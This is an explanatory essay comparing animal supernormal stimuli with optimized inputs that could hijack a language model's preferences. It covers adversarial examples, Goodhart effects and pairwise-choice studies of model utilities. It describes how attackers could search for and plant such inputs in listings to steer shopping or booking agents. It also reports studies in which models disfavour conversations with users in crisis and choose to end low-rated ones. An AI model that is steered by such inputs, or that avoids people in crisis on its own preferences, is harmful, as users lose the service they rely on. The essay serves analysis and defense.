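# Superstimulus inputs for language models: whether optimized inputs can take over a model's preferences, and how attackers could use them

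## Supernormal stimuli in animals and what the comparison asks of a language model

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is an input that draws a stronger response than any of the natural inputs that shaped the response. The term comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, where Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues used it in the mid-twentieth century for artificial objects that birds and fish responded to more vigorously than to the real thing. Language models also respond to some inputs more than others, and training has shaped their responses somewhat as evolution shaped animals' responses. If a computer search can find text or images that a model responds to more strongly than anything in ordinary use, then anyone who can place them in a web page or document may be able to steer the model.

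The animal experiments are less dramatic than their reputation suggests, and their details determine what evidence a claim about superstimuli in language models would need.

### Sign stimuli and dummy eggs

An animal acting on instinct usually responds to a few features of an object rather than the whole. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, called these features sign stimuli. His clearest case was the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose male grows a red belly in spring and drives rivals from its territory. Tinbergen and a colleague lowered models into more than twenty occupied territories. The males attacked models with red undersides much more than neutral ones. The exact shape hardly mattered, but the position of the red did, since a red back was far less effective than a red belly. The ornithologist David Lack got a similar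 result with robins, which attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

Neither result shows a supernormal stimulus, because the tuft of feathers drew a stronger response than a stuffed juvenile, not a stronger response than a live rival. The experiments do show how coarse a check the animal applies.

Tinbergen and Booy offered herring gulls wooden eggs in blue, yellow, black and white, and the birds sat on all of them equally readily. When given a red egg, a gull began to sit, pecked at the egg, and began to sit again. Tinbergen thought that the egg's shape prompted the gull to sit and its red colour prompted it to peck, but that if the gull managed to settle, the feel of the egg controlled its behaviour and the colour no longer mattered.

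His pupil Gerard Baerends decorated about two hundred fake eggs, some of them giant or square, and he and his students swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls cared a great deal about shape and size but little about dots or colour. They left flat eggs lying outside the nest but would do almost anything to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners. Konrad Lorenz, Tinbergen's collaborator, also got greylag geese to retrieve a gigantic egg, according to Psych Web's *Summary classic ethology*.

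### The gull chick and the red rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red patch on its parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported showing chicks a series of slightly altered model heads. The chicks pecked more often when the bill was long and narrow. They responded most strongly to a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looked quite unlike a gull.

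A related result of Tinbergen's did need correcting. He showed chicks model heads with bill patches of different colours, and later writers cite the result as a preference for red. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that the chicks in the original data pecked more at a black patch. Tinbergen blamed his design, which showed the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures without running the fairer version. Ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions and found that red came first only when every model appeared equally often, because the extra showings had made the chicks lose interest in the red model. Tinbergen's hunch was therefore sound, but his published accounts came to differ greatly from his data, as ten Cate describes in a companion article whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces.

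The correction applies to patch colour, not to the rod. The best numbers for the rod come from Ross-Smith's (2009) doctoral thesis on a closely related species, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. She tested 31 incubator-hatched chicks with the rod, a flat painted card head in profile and a card head seen from below. The rod drew 21.7 pecks per 30 seconds, about a quarter more than the profile (17.1), and the view from below drew 16.2. The test did not include a living parent.

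Exaggeration also had a limit. Among rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick, pecking peaked at 3 to 4.5 millimetres and declined for thinner and thicker rods.

Chicks' preference for stripes looked much stronger when they chose between two objects than when they saw one at a time. Ross-Smith gave ten chicks a red strip with stripes 3 millimetres wide and a plain red strip side by side, and they pecked the striped one 16.3 times on average and the plain one 1.4 times. When a card head was shown by itself, adding stripes raised pecking only from 10.4 to 17.1. The comparison is rough because the objects differ, but a side-by-side choice can apparently make a moderate advantage much larger. Tinbergen distrusted such choices because an animal often reacts to whichever dummy it sees first. Researchers who ask language models to pick between two options also have to control for order.

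### How separate features add up

Several sign stimuli usually act together. They combine by heterogeneous summation, which means that each feature contributes to the same response and the size of the response depends on their total. Tinbergen took this rule from Alfred Seitz's work on cichlid fish and illustrated it with the grayling butterfly, whose males chase passing females. Males chased dummy females most when the dummies were dark, fluttering and close. Painting a pale, gliding dummy dark increased the chases as much as making it flutter did.

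In symbols, the animal responds when

*i* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ > *T*

where *i* is its internal motivation, each *e* is the contribution of one feature, and *T* is the threshold. One consequence is a trap for experimenters. If the response survives the removal of a feature, that feature may still matter, because the others may have been enough to clear the threshold.

Ross-Smith tested the rule on the rod by giving card heads one of its features at a time and showing them to 22 chicks.

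| Object | Pecks per 30 seconds | Gain over plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain card head | 10.4 | – |
| Head with thin bill | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Head with long bill | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Head with red bill | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Head with striped bill | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Red rod with three stripes | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The four separate gains add up to 10.95 pecks, compared with 10.5 for the rod. The figures are close, but the stripes accounted for most of the total, and the gains from length and thinness were too small to distinguish from chance.

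The pattern did not hold in her next series, where she gave each head three of the four features. Pecking rose for almost every stimulus. Even the plain head drew 20.1 pecks, about double its earlier score and close to the rod's 22.0. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks reach a ceiling once enough features are present, and that seeing many attractive objects in a row made them peck more in general. The score for one stimulus therefore depends partly on the other stimuli in the series.

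With summation, the effects of separate features add up, so an experimenter can make a superstimulus simply by combining features in proportions that no gull has. Cues that control a language model's answers sometimes add up similarly.

### What it means to optimize an input

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then combine these vectors to produce a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the numbers that control this arithmetic, called weights. Models that accept images also convert patches of each image into vectors, so images and text go through much of the same computation.

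Suppose a user asks a model to choose between A and B. A researcher can read off the probability of each answer and compute the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*P*(A) / *P*(B))

Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and an 80 per cent probability of choosing A gives about 1.4. This scale is useful for studying cues whose effects add up. A cue that adds 2 units moves an even split to 88 per cent for A, but a model already at 98 per cent only to 99.7.

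"Model preference" here means a regular tendency to choose one option over another, and does not imply that the model feels anything. A model acquires these tendencies in training, whereas a chick hatches with its preference for red. But animals can also learn exaggerated preferences, through an effect called peak shift, which Ross-Smith reviews. When experimenters reward an animal for responding to one colour but not to a neighbouring one, the animal then responds most to a colour beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one.

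Training changes the weights and optimizing an input leaves them fixed. The searcher picks a score *s*(*x*), such as the log-odds that the model chooses *x*, and looks for the input with the highest score:

*x*\* = argmax *s*(*x*), over all allowed inputs *x*

White-box searchers have the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to each number in the input would alter the score. This works directly on the pixels of an image. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so a search over text must either try substitutions or optimize vectors that stand in for words, called a soft prompt, which an ordinary user cannot type into a chatbot. Black-box searchers see only inputs and outputs, so they try variants and keep the best. An input found on one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. This matters to an attacker who lacks access to the target's weights.

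Tinbergen and Perdeck in effect ran a black-box search by hand when they tested altered heads, and they could test only the heads they could build. A computer can try many thousands of variants. Researchers have already run such searches for inputs that language models prefer, called euphorics.

### Four tests for a superstimulus

The animal work suggests four things to ask of an optimized input:

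1. Choice: does it beat every natural alternative?
2. Shared system: does it work through the system that handles ordinary inputs?
3. Persistence: does its pull survive repeated exposure?
4. Defeated purpose: does following it defeat the purpose that shaped the response?

Only the choice test follows from the ethologists' definition. The other tests help distinguish a superstimulus from a malfunction, a passing novelty or a harmless taste, and the gull chick does not clearly pass all of them.

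In the choice tests, the rod beat heads made of card, which were a weak comparison. A language-model experiment has the same weakness if it compares an optimized input with bland sentences. A fair comparison would use the most attractive ordinary text or image that anyone can find.

Even for the chick, it is an open question whether the rod acts on the same system as the parent's bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the bill seen from below, but Ross-Smith found that a card head shown from that angle did no better than one in profile. She leans towards the idea that the rod resembles food, since young chicks eat reddish, segmented worms, though she could not rule out an accident of the nervous system. Conover and Miller had noticed that chicks called to realistic heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods while pecking hard at them. If chicks treat the rod as food, it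 triggers a feeding response and not the begging response it is known for. The corresponding worry for a language model is that an optimized string disrupts the model's processing without acting on its preferences, and behaviour alone may not show which has happened.

The chicks do worst on persistence. They tired of the red model when it was shown too often, and Ross-Smith's chicks pecked less at whatever she presented third. Language models differ in a way that favours an attacker. A language model with fixed weights and no stored memory starts its thousandth conversation in the same state as its first. Its response to an input can wear out only within a conversation, through an agent's saved notes, or through further training.

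A chick that pecks at a knitting needle gets no food, so the pecking fails to serve its purpose. Cuckoo chicks do more harm, because their large gapes and intense calls can lead a host bird to feed another species' young. For a language model, someone has to specify what a response is for before judging whether an input has defeated that purpose. An assistant's preference for one picture over another matters little if it still serves its user equally well.

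### What a model likes, answers and pursues

An attacker might change a model's preferences, its answers, or what it pursues over time, and evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others. If an agent books hotels, an optimized photograph might change its preferences so that it favours one hotel across many differently worded questions. A string hidden in a listing might make it output that hotel's name once and change nothing else. A lure might draw it away from the booking, so that an hour later it is still working on something the user never requested.

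Animals show the same separation. Herring gulls both sat on the red egg and pecked at it, so no single scale of liking describes their response. Tinbergen's digger wasp, which hunts honeybees, better illustrates how behaviour unfolds over time. The wasp hovers beside almost any moving object of about the right size, even a stick on a thread. It seizes the object only if the object smells of bee, and stings only after a further cue, probably touch. A dummy that fully triggers hovering can therefore fail to trigger seizing. Requiring an agent to check a budget before it pays may offer similar protection, provided the lure does not also influence the check.

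## Why optimization should find inputs that a learned preference overrates

Training shapes a model's responses to the inputs in its training data but leaves its responses to other inputs largely to chance, and someone searching for high-scoring inputs can try any of them. Research on animal learning, image classifiers and the statistics of selection gives separate reasons to expect some unfamiliar inputs to score higher than any natural one, along with some reasons for doubt.

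### Peak shift

Peak shift, in which a trained animal responds most to something beyond the rewarded stimulus, follows from a simple account of generalization. An animal rewarded for pecking at one colour also pecks at similar colours, though less as the similarity falls. If pecking at a second colour earns nothing, the animal learns to hold back from that colour, and its reluctance also spreads to similar ones. Suppose that both effects follow bell curves of the same width, with the rewarded colour at 0, the unrewarded colour one width away at −1, and the reluctance half as strong as the attraction. The net response to a colour *x* is then

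*r*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) − ½ exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2)

This curve peaks at 0.29, where the response is about 6 per cent stronger than at the rewarded colour. With the unrewarded colour three widths away, the peak moves only to 0.02. *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* likewise describes peak shift in real animals as most prominent when the stimuli are very similar. According to *When time matters*, unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one should cancel out and leave the peak where it was.

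The shift in this example is small, and the response at *x* = 2 is less than a fifth of that to the rewarded colour. Animals' responses usually decline like this at the extremes, but Lee and Livesey (2018) explain in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* that people's often do not. Someone who has worked out that one category is darker than the other finds the darkest example easiest to classify, even if it looks nothing like the training examples. Lee and Livesey trained people to sort patterns of nine coloured circles. Those who could apply their rule throughout the test responded more accurately towards the extremes, while those who could apply it on only half the trials showed a peak shift.

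A language model might generalize in either way. If its preference resembles the pigeon's or the bee's, exaggerating an input soon stops making the model prefer it more. But if the preference resembles a rule such as "more detailed is better", an optimizer can keep adding detail to find inputs the model prefers even more.

### Simulated birds with a taste for long tails

In 1993 the zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used a small neural network to imitate a female bird choosing a mate. They trained it to respond strongly to males with long tails and weakly to males with short ones, as Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* reported at the time. The network then responded even more strongly to tails longer than any it had been trained on. Enquist and Arak concluded that such biases are inevitable in any system that recognizes signals, and that they could drive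 the evolution of extravagant ornaments.

In *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology* (2000), Kamo and two colleagues rebuilt Enquist and Arak's network and could not reproduce their result. The network had a retina of 6 by 6 cells, ten hidden units and one output. Kamo trained populations of 20 networks to accept a bird with a two-square tail and to reject both a bird with a one-square tail and a set of random patterns. Each new generation consisted of two copies of each of the ten best networks, with small random changes. After 10,000 generations, the networks accepted the two-square tail 98.1 per cent of the time and the one-square tail 2.6 per cent. They often accepted a three-square tail too, but less often than the two-square one. Kamo suspected that Enquist and Arak had trained their networks less thoroughly, but their paper gave too little detail to be sure.

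This seriously weakens the claim of inevitability, but it does not show that the trained networks had no superstimulus. The correct bird already drew a response 98.1 per cent of the time, so no other pattern could do much better. Kamo also tested only a handful of the roughly 69 billion black-and-white patterns that a 6 by 6 grid allows. In a later simulation, Kamo trained a new network in each generation and had it choose between the old signal and a mutant. The signals became more exaggerated than they did when networks inherited their preferences. Another critique, *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, disputes that such simple networks respond to exaggerated signals as real animals do. The simulations therefore support only the conclusion that learning to discriminate can produce exaggerated preferences, depending on how training goes.

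### Many small changes that add up

A searcher can also raise a score without exaggerating anything that a person would notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced such errors to simple addition. Suppose that a model scores an image by multiplying each of its *n* values by a weight and adding up the results. If a searcher moves every value by a small amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the score, the total rises by

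*ε* × *m* × *n*

where *m* is the average size of a weight. The change to each value stays tiny, but the change to the score grows with the number of values.

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, three per pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store is 1/255. Moving every value by one step in the direction that raises the score makes no visible difference to the picture, but it raises the score by 196,608/255, or about 771, times the average weight. With an average weight of 0.01, the rise is 7.7. If the score is the log-odds of choosing this image over another, that raises the probability of choosing it from 50 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

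Random changes of the same size barely move the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical effect is smaller by a factor of √*n*, which here is 443, so the score moves by about 0.017. A developer who tested the model with random noise would conclude that it was stable. Training on noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained on randomly perturbed images still got 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial images wrong. Training on adversarial images cut the error rate on them from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

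They also tested a linear classifier that misclassified 1.6 per cent of handwritten 3s and 7s. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction that favoured the wrong digit, it misclassified 99 per cent, although people could still read the digits.

The rise grows in proportion to *n* only if the weights stay the same size as images get larger. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, the rise grows only as √*n*, and if they shrink as 1/*n*, it does not grow at all. A linear classifier is vulnerable to small adversarial changes when its score for an input is small compared with the length of its weight vector (*Mathematical theory of deep learning*, 2024), but some linear classifiers don't meet this condition.

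Deep networks are also not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually fall in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Simple addition is therefore an incomplete explanation for deep networks. Someone with the weights can still optimize an input, because they can recalculate the direction that raises the score after every step.

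Inputs that resemble no training example are the closest parallel to the gull chick's red rod. A linear score keeps rising as an input moves further in the right direction, however strange the input becomes. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, it gave some digit a probability above 50 per cent for 98 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 93 per cent.

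### Picking the winner on a noisy score

Words can't be changed in tiny steps, as pixel values can be changed by 1/255, so a search over ordinary text compares whole candidates and keeps the best. The risk here is statistical and is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

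El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a bare model:

score = value + error

For a language model choosing hotels, the score could be how strongly it favours a listing, and the value how well the hotel suits the user. Suppose the score is the sum of the value and an independent error, both following a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 listings averages about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the top listing's value is about 2.3.

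The searcher still gets a value of 2.3, which is far above average but below the 3.2 that choosing directly on value would have achieved. With normally distributed errors, harder selection wastes effort but keeps finding better options. The share of the winner's score that is value depends on the variances of value and error. If the errors are independent and have four times the variance of value, only a fifth of the score is value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formula that also covers correlated errors.

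Errors behave very differently if their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve, as with financial returns. One example is an error that is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*³.

| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's value, normal errors | Heavy-tailed error that one candidate in this many exceeds |
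|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 100 |

No candidate in a million has a value anywhere near 100, so a score of 100 is nearly all error. With these heavy-tailed errors, a candidate that scores 4.6 has an expected value of about 1.3. At a score of 10 the expected value is 0.4, and at 100 it is 0.04, which is hardly better than picking at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, in general, if errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected value back to the average.

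A good score on ordinary tests does little to show that a learned preference will hold up against optimized inputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, when errors are heavy-tailed, a measure that correlates at 0.99 with the goal can safely pick out roughly the top 14 per cent of options, but no smaller a share. Safely picking the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995, and an attacker who keeps the best of a thousand variants is picking the top 0.1 per cent.

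The size of an error can also depend on the option's value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only options of middling value, between −1 and 1, have any error. Those errors are normally distributed, yet an extreme score almost always belongs to a middling option with a large error. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains the declines in quality that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) documents for small reward models. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the least valuable options have the largest errors, and selecting for high scores drives the expected value down to its minimum. This case seems the most worrying for language models, because strange strings of text are usually worthless to a user and training has done the least to keep their scores accurate.

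### Why ordinary use may never reach such inputs

All of this applies only when someone is searching for a high score. A model trained to generate portraits produces normal faces because it samples from the range of faces it has learned. Searching for the picture that a face detector scores highest can instead produce something monstrous. Typical outputs stay within the range where a high score goes with meeting the goal, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the danger to optimizing hard enough to leave that range.

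Kwa and colleagues give an example of how far outside that range a search can go. They looked for token sequences that a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text from the chatbot Llama 2. Llama 2 had about a one in 10⁵⁸² chance of writing that sequence, so ordinary sampling would almost certainly never produce it. The scores of 16,000 normal outputs showed no sign of a heavy tail, although a sample of that size cannot reveal much about events so rare.

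This is good evidence that users won't stumble on such inputs. It is less reassuring when outsiders write what the model reads, because an attacker can supply the string instead of waiting for the model to generate it. A seller who tests hundreds of descriptions and keeps the one shopping agents pick most often is also running a search, perhaps without intending an attack.

Another objection is that optimized inputs may not exploit errors. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial images contain real features that help identify objects but that people do not notice. According to the summary in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), a classifier can learn its categories from adversarial examples alone. If optimized inputs work this way, they act through the same system as ordinary inputs, which makes them better candidates for superstimuli. They can still mislead,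 because a search can produce a useful cue without the thing it usually indicates, just as a chick can be shown a red patch that is not on a parent's bill.

A preference that levels off is the more promising solution. An agent that needs any hotel under £150 within a mile of the station can treat all qualifying hotels as equally good, so an extravagant listing gains nothing over a plain one. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, but that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. A false listing can also still earn the maximum reward.

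Some networks are designed so that their response doesn't keep growing as inputs become more extreme. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds most to inputs near a stored example and less to anything further away. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a small network of this kind never mistook random noise for a digit. Adversarial images still fooled it more than half the time, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. However, the deeper versions they built that resisted attack failed to learn even their training data well. The networks that are easiest to train respond more linearly, which makes them easier to manipulate.

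### Scale, search effort and access to weights

The theory's clearest prediction is that larger inputs should give a searcher more leverage. Images and soft prompts offer many thousands of values to adjust in tiny steps, while a short piece of text does not. The theory is much less clear about the effect of model size. A larger model may make smaller errors on ordinary inputs, but an attacker looks for its rarest errors, and average accuracy does not measure how large those are. Combining models does not clearly solve the problem either. Goodfellow and colleagues built an ensemble of twelve networks, and it had an error rate of 87.9 per cent on adversarial images designed against just one of them.

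More search should always raise the winning score, but how fast it rises depends on the errors. With normal errors, going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only 2.3 to the score. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the same increase multiplies the largest error by ten. An experimenter can therefore plot the best score against the number of candidates to get an early sign of which kind of error is present. They still need a separate measure of value to tell whether the winner is any good.

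Access to the weights should matter most for images. A white-box searcher can calculate the best direction to change all 196,608 values at once, while a black-box searcher who tested them one at a time would need nearly 200,000 queries. An attacker without the weights may be able to get round this by optimizing inputs on a similar model and transferring them to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with one network and tested them on a simple linear classifier and a radial basis function network. When both the original network and the second model made a mistake, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the original 84.6 per cent of the time, and the radial basis function network 54.3 per cent. They attributed the agreement to models learning similar weights from similar data. If that is right, optimized inputs should transfer best between models with similar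 training, and an input that exploits a quirk of one model should fail on the rest.

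## Choice experiments: whether models have preferences that can be hijacked

Searching for inputs that a model prefers makes sense only if the model has preferences. If its choices changed whenever someone reworded the question, an input that won under one wording could lose under the next, and an attacker would have confused the model without taking over its preferences. Researchers test for stable preferences by giving a model thousands of choices and checking whether its answers are consistent with one another.

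### How choices become numbers

The standard method is forced pairwise choice. The model reads two options labelled A and B and must answer with one letter. Experimenters ask about each pair several times and count how often the model picks each option. They swap the order between trials because many models favour one position.

They then fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives every option a mean *μ* and a spread *σ*. It treats each choice as a contest between two random draws, one from each option's normal distribution, and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing A over B is

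*P*(A over B) = Φ( (*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) / √(*σ*(A)² + *σ*(B)²) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The means are the fitted utilities.

Suppose an agent that books travel has to choose between three hotels. The Anchor has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.6, the Bell a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.8, and the Crown a mean of −0.5 and a spread of 0.8. For the Anchor and the Bell, the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the agent picks the Anchor with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent. It picks the Bell over the Crown 67 per cent of the time. From the same numbers, we can predict without testing the pair that it will pick the Anchor over the Crown 93 per cent of the time.

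That prediction can fail. If the agent picked the Crown over the Anchor 60 per cent of the time, no set of means could account for its choices, because each hotel's mean would have to be higher than the next one's, and the last hotel's higher than the first's. Experimenters therefore fit the numbers to some pairs and check them on others. The share of choices in those other pairs that the numbers predict correctly is a measure of coherence.

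The two parameters also help to distinguish hijacking from confusion. Suppose the Crown's owner adds text to its listing. If the text raises the Crown's mean to 4, the agent picks it over the Anchor 99.9 per cent of the time. If the text only makes the agent's answers erratic, the mean stays at −0.5 and the spread grows. With a spread of 10, the agent picks the Crown 44 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent, even though it does not prefer the Crown. Text that makes the agent always answer "A" also raises the Crown's share to 50 per cent, because the experimenter swaps the order of the options. But text that orders the agent to choose the Crown would raise the mean, so the experimenter cannot distinguish preference from obedience by looking at choices alone.

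### Coherence rises with scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. The researchers wrote 500 one-sentence outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 models and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only a selection. They concentrated on outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons and on pairs whose fitted means were close, where another answer would tell them most.

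Models that scored higher on a standard knowledge exam gave more coherent answers. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices on new pairs more accurately.

Coherent rankings of such a list are limited evidence that a model has preferences, because it could rank a fall in world poverty above an asteroid strike just by reporting what people generally want. Mazeika and colleagues partly answered this objection by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and comparing the replies with its fitted utilities. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This links the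 forced choices to freer ones, but both are still answers to questions.

The most useful finding for an attacker may be that more capable models had more similar utilities, which should make it easier to transfer an optimized input from one model to another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data causes this similarity.

Training can also change these preferences. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. A developer could use the same method to remove a preference that attackers exploit.

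### Which conversation made the model happier

Scenarios about imagined asteroids differ greatly from what a deployed model reads. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models, fitting utilities in the same way to conversations, images and audio clips. According to the philosopher Iwan Williams's review of the evidence, *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they placed two transcripts in a model's context as if it had taken part in both, then asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The model had to answer A or B. In twelve models with public weights, the fitted utilities predicted 84.6 per cent of choices.

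Ren and colleagues also showed models single conversations and asked them to rate how happy each had made them, from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between these ratings and the utilities from pairwise choices was 0.47, and the two agreed more closely in more capable models. At 0.47, one measure accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in the other, so a conversation's rating is only a rough guide to whether the model would pick it from a pair. Because both questions ask about happiness, a model that had learned which conversations people describe as happy would produce some agreement.

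Pairwise choices cannot show whether an option is good or merely the less bad of two, because adding the same amount to every mean leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ren and colleagues therefore used a further technique to locate a zero point between positive and negative experiences. The nonprofit that ran the study lists scores on both sides of it on its web page, Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*. Some of them are:

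| Type of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Low-quality text written for search engines | −1.17 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempting a jailbreak | −1.63 |

A user in crisis scores almost as low as a user trying to break the model's safeguards. An assistant that acted on this ranking would avoid some of the people who most need help, so even a stable preference can conflict with the assistant's purpose.

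Larger models gave negative responses more often. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reported that smaller models scored higher than larger ones in every family tested, on a fixed set of 500 realistic conversations. Ren told Gioino that larger models may register rudeness more acutely and distinguish more finely between experiences. If that is right, larger models rate conversations further apart, which makes the order of their ratings harder to reverse by accident.

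The researchers also told models, in a note at the start of each conversation, that they could call a function to end it at any point. Models were more likely to do so in conversations with low fitted utilities. This is better evidence than a rating because the choice has a consequence, but the correlation was much stronger for some models than for others. Williams also suggests that the correlation could have a different cause, since a model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might both end those conversations and call them sad. The researchers gave models no way to prolong a conversation, so the experiment doesn't test whether good content would keep a model in one, which is what an attacker using a lure would need.

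Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that a model might instead be playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Whether or not models feel anything, if a preference belongs to a character, someone who changes the character may change the preference without optimizing an input.

### The same question in other words

Changing the role a model is told to play changes some of its choices. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models of the time to judge pairs of job application letters. Each pair contained the same letter rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers told the models to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They thought these roles should not affect judgements of quality, but the role shifted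 ratings significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions.

Asking for a reason before the rating had an even larger effect on some letters. It moved ratings by 0.77 where one letter took a long-term outlook and the other a short-term one, but by only 0.015 where they differed in attitude to hierarchy. Models also gave more extreme ratings when they compared two letters than when they rated each one alone. Pairwise choices may therefore exaggerate a preference, as with the gull chicks and stripes.

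Khan and colleagues also asked the models 180 opinion-survey questions. They listed the possible answers in ascending or descending order, and asked for either an answer's number or its text. These changes do not alter a question's meaning, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

One of *Utility Engineering*'s best-known results is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices. In their most pointed test, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way or the other, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

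GPT-4o's lean disappears once the model can decline to choose, so it is weak evidence that the model values some lives ten times as much as others. GPT-4o may still have a lean despite its neutral answers. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright, and developers have good reason to train models to say that all lives count equally.

An agent's vulnerability to hijacking depends on the choice format it faces in deployment. A shopping agent that has to buy one of two kettles is making a forced choice, so a weak preference can decide the purchase. An agent that can report a tie or ask its user doesn't have to choose, so giving agents that option is an easy way to protect against manipulation when they have little preference either way.

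Newer models are still sensitive to wording, though less uniformly than these results might suggest. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) started from the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and used a language model to paraphrase it into 50 versions. The study used all 50 to ask five fairly small models about pairs of baby names, numbers and fictional cities, with every pair in both orders, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per set.

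Averaged over all the wordings, the models agreed on several tastes:

| Feature | Win rate, lowest to highest across the five models |
|---|---|
| Higher of two numbers | 70 to 79 per cent |
| Name given to more babies in 2020 | 65 to 75 per cent |
| Name that starts with a vowel | 60 to 76 per cent |
| Name given to more babies in 1960 | 34 to 42 per cent |

The wording of the question could strengthen, weaken or reverse these preferences. When asked which of two names it would "put first", a model almost always chose the one that came first alphabetically, which is a reasonable reading of the question. Other wording effects had no obvious explanation. The order of the options also mattered, but its effect varied. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name it saw 82 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 Mini chose the first city only 39 per cent of the time.

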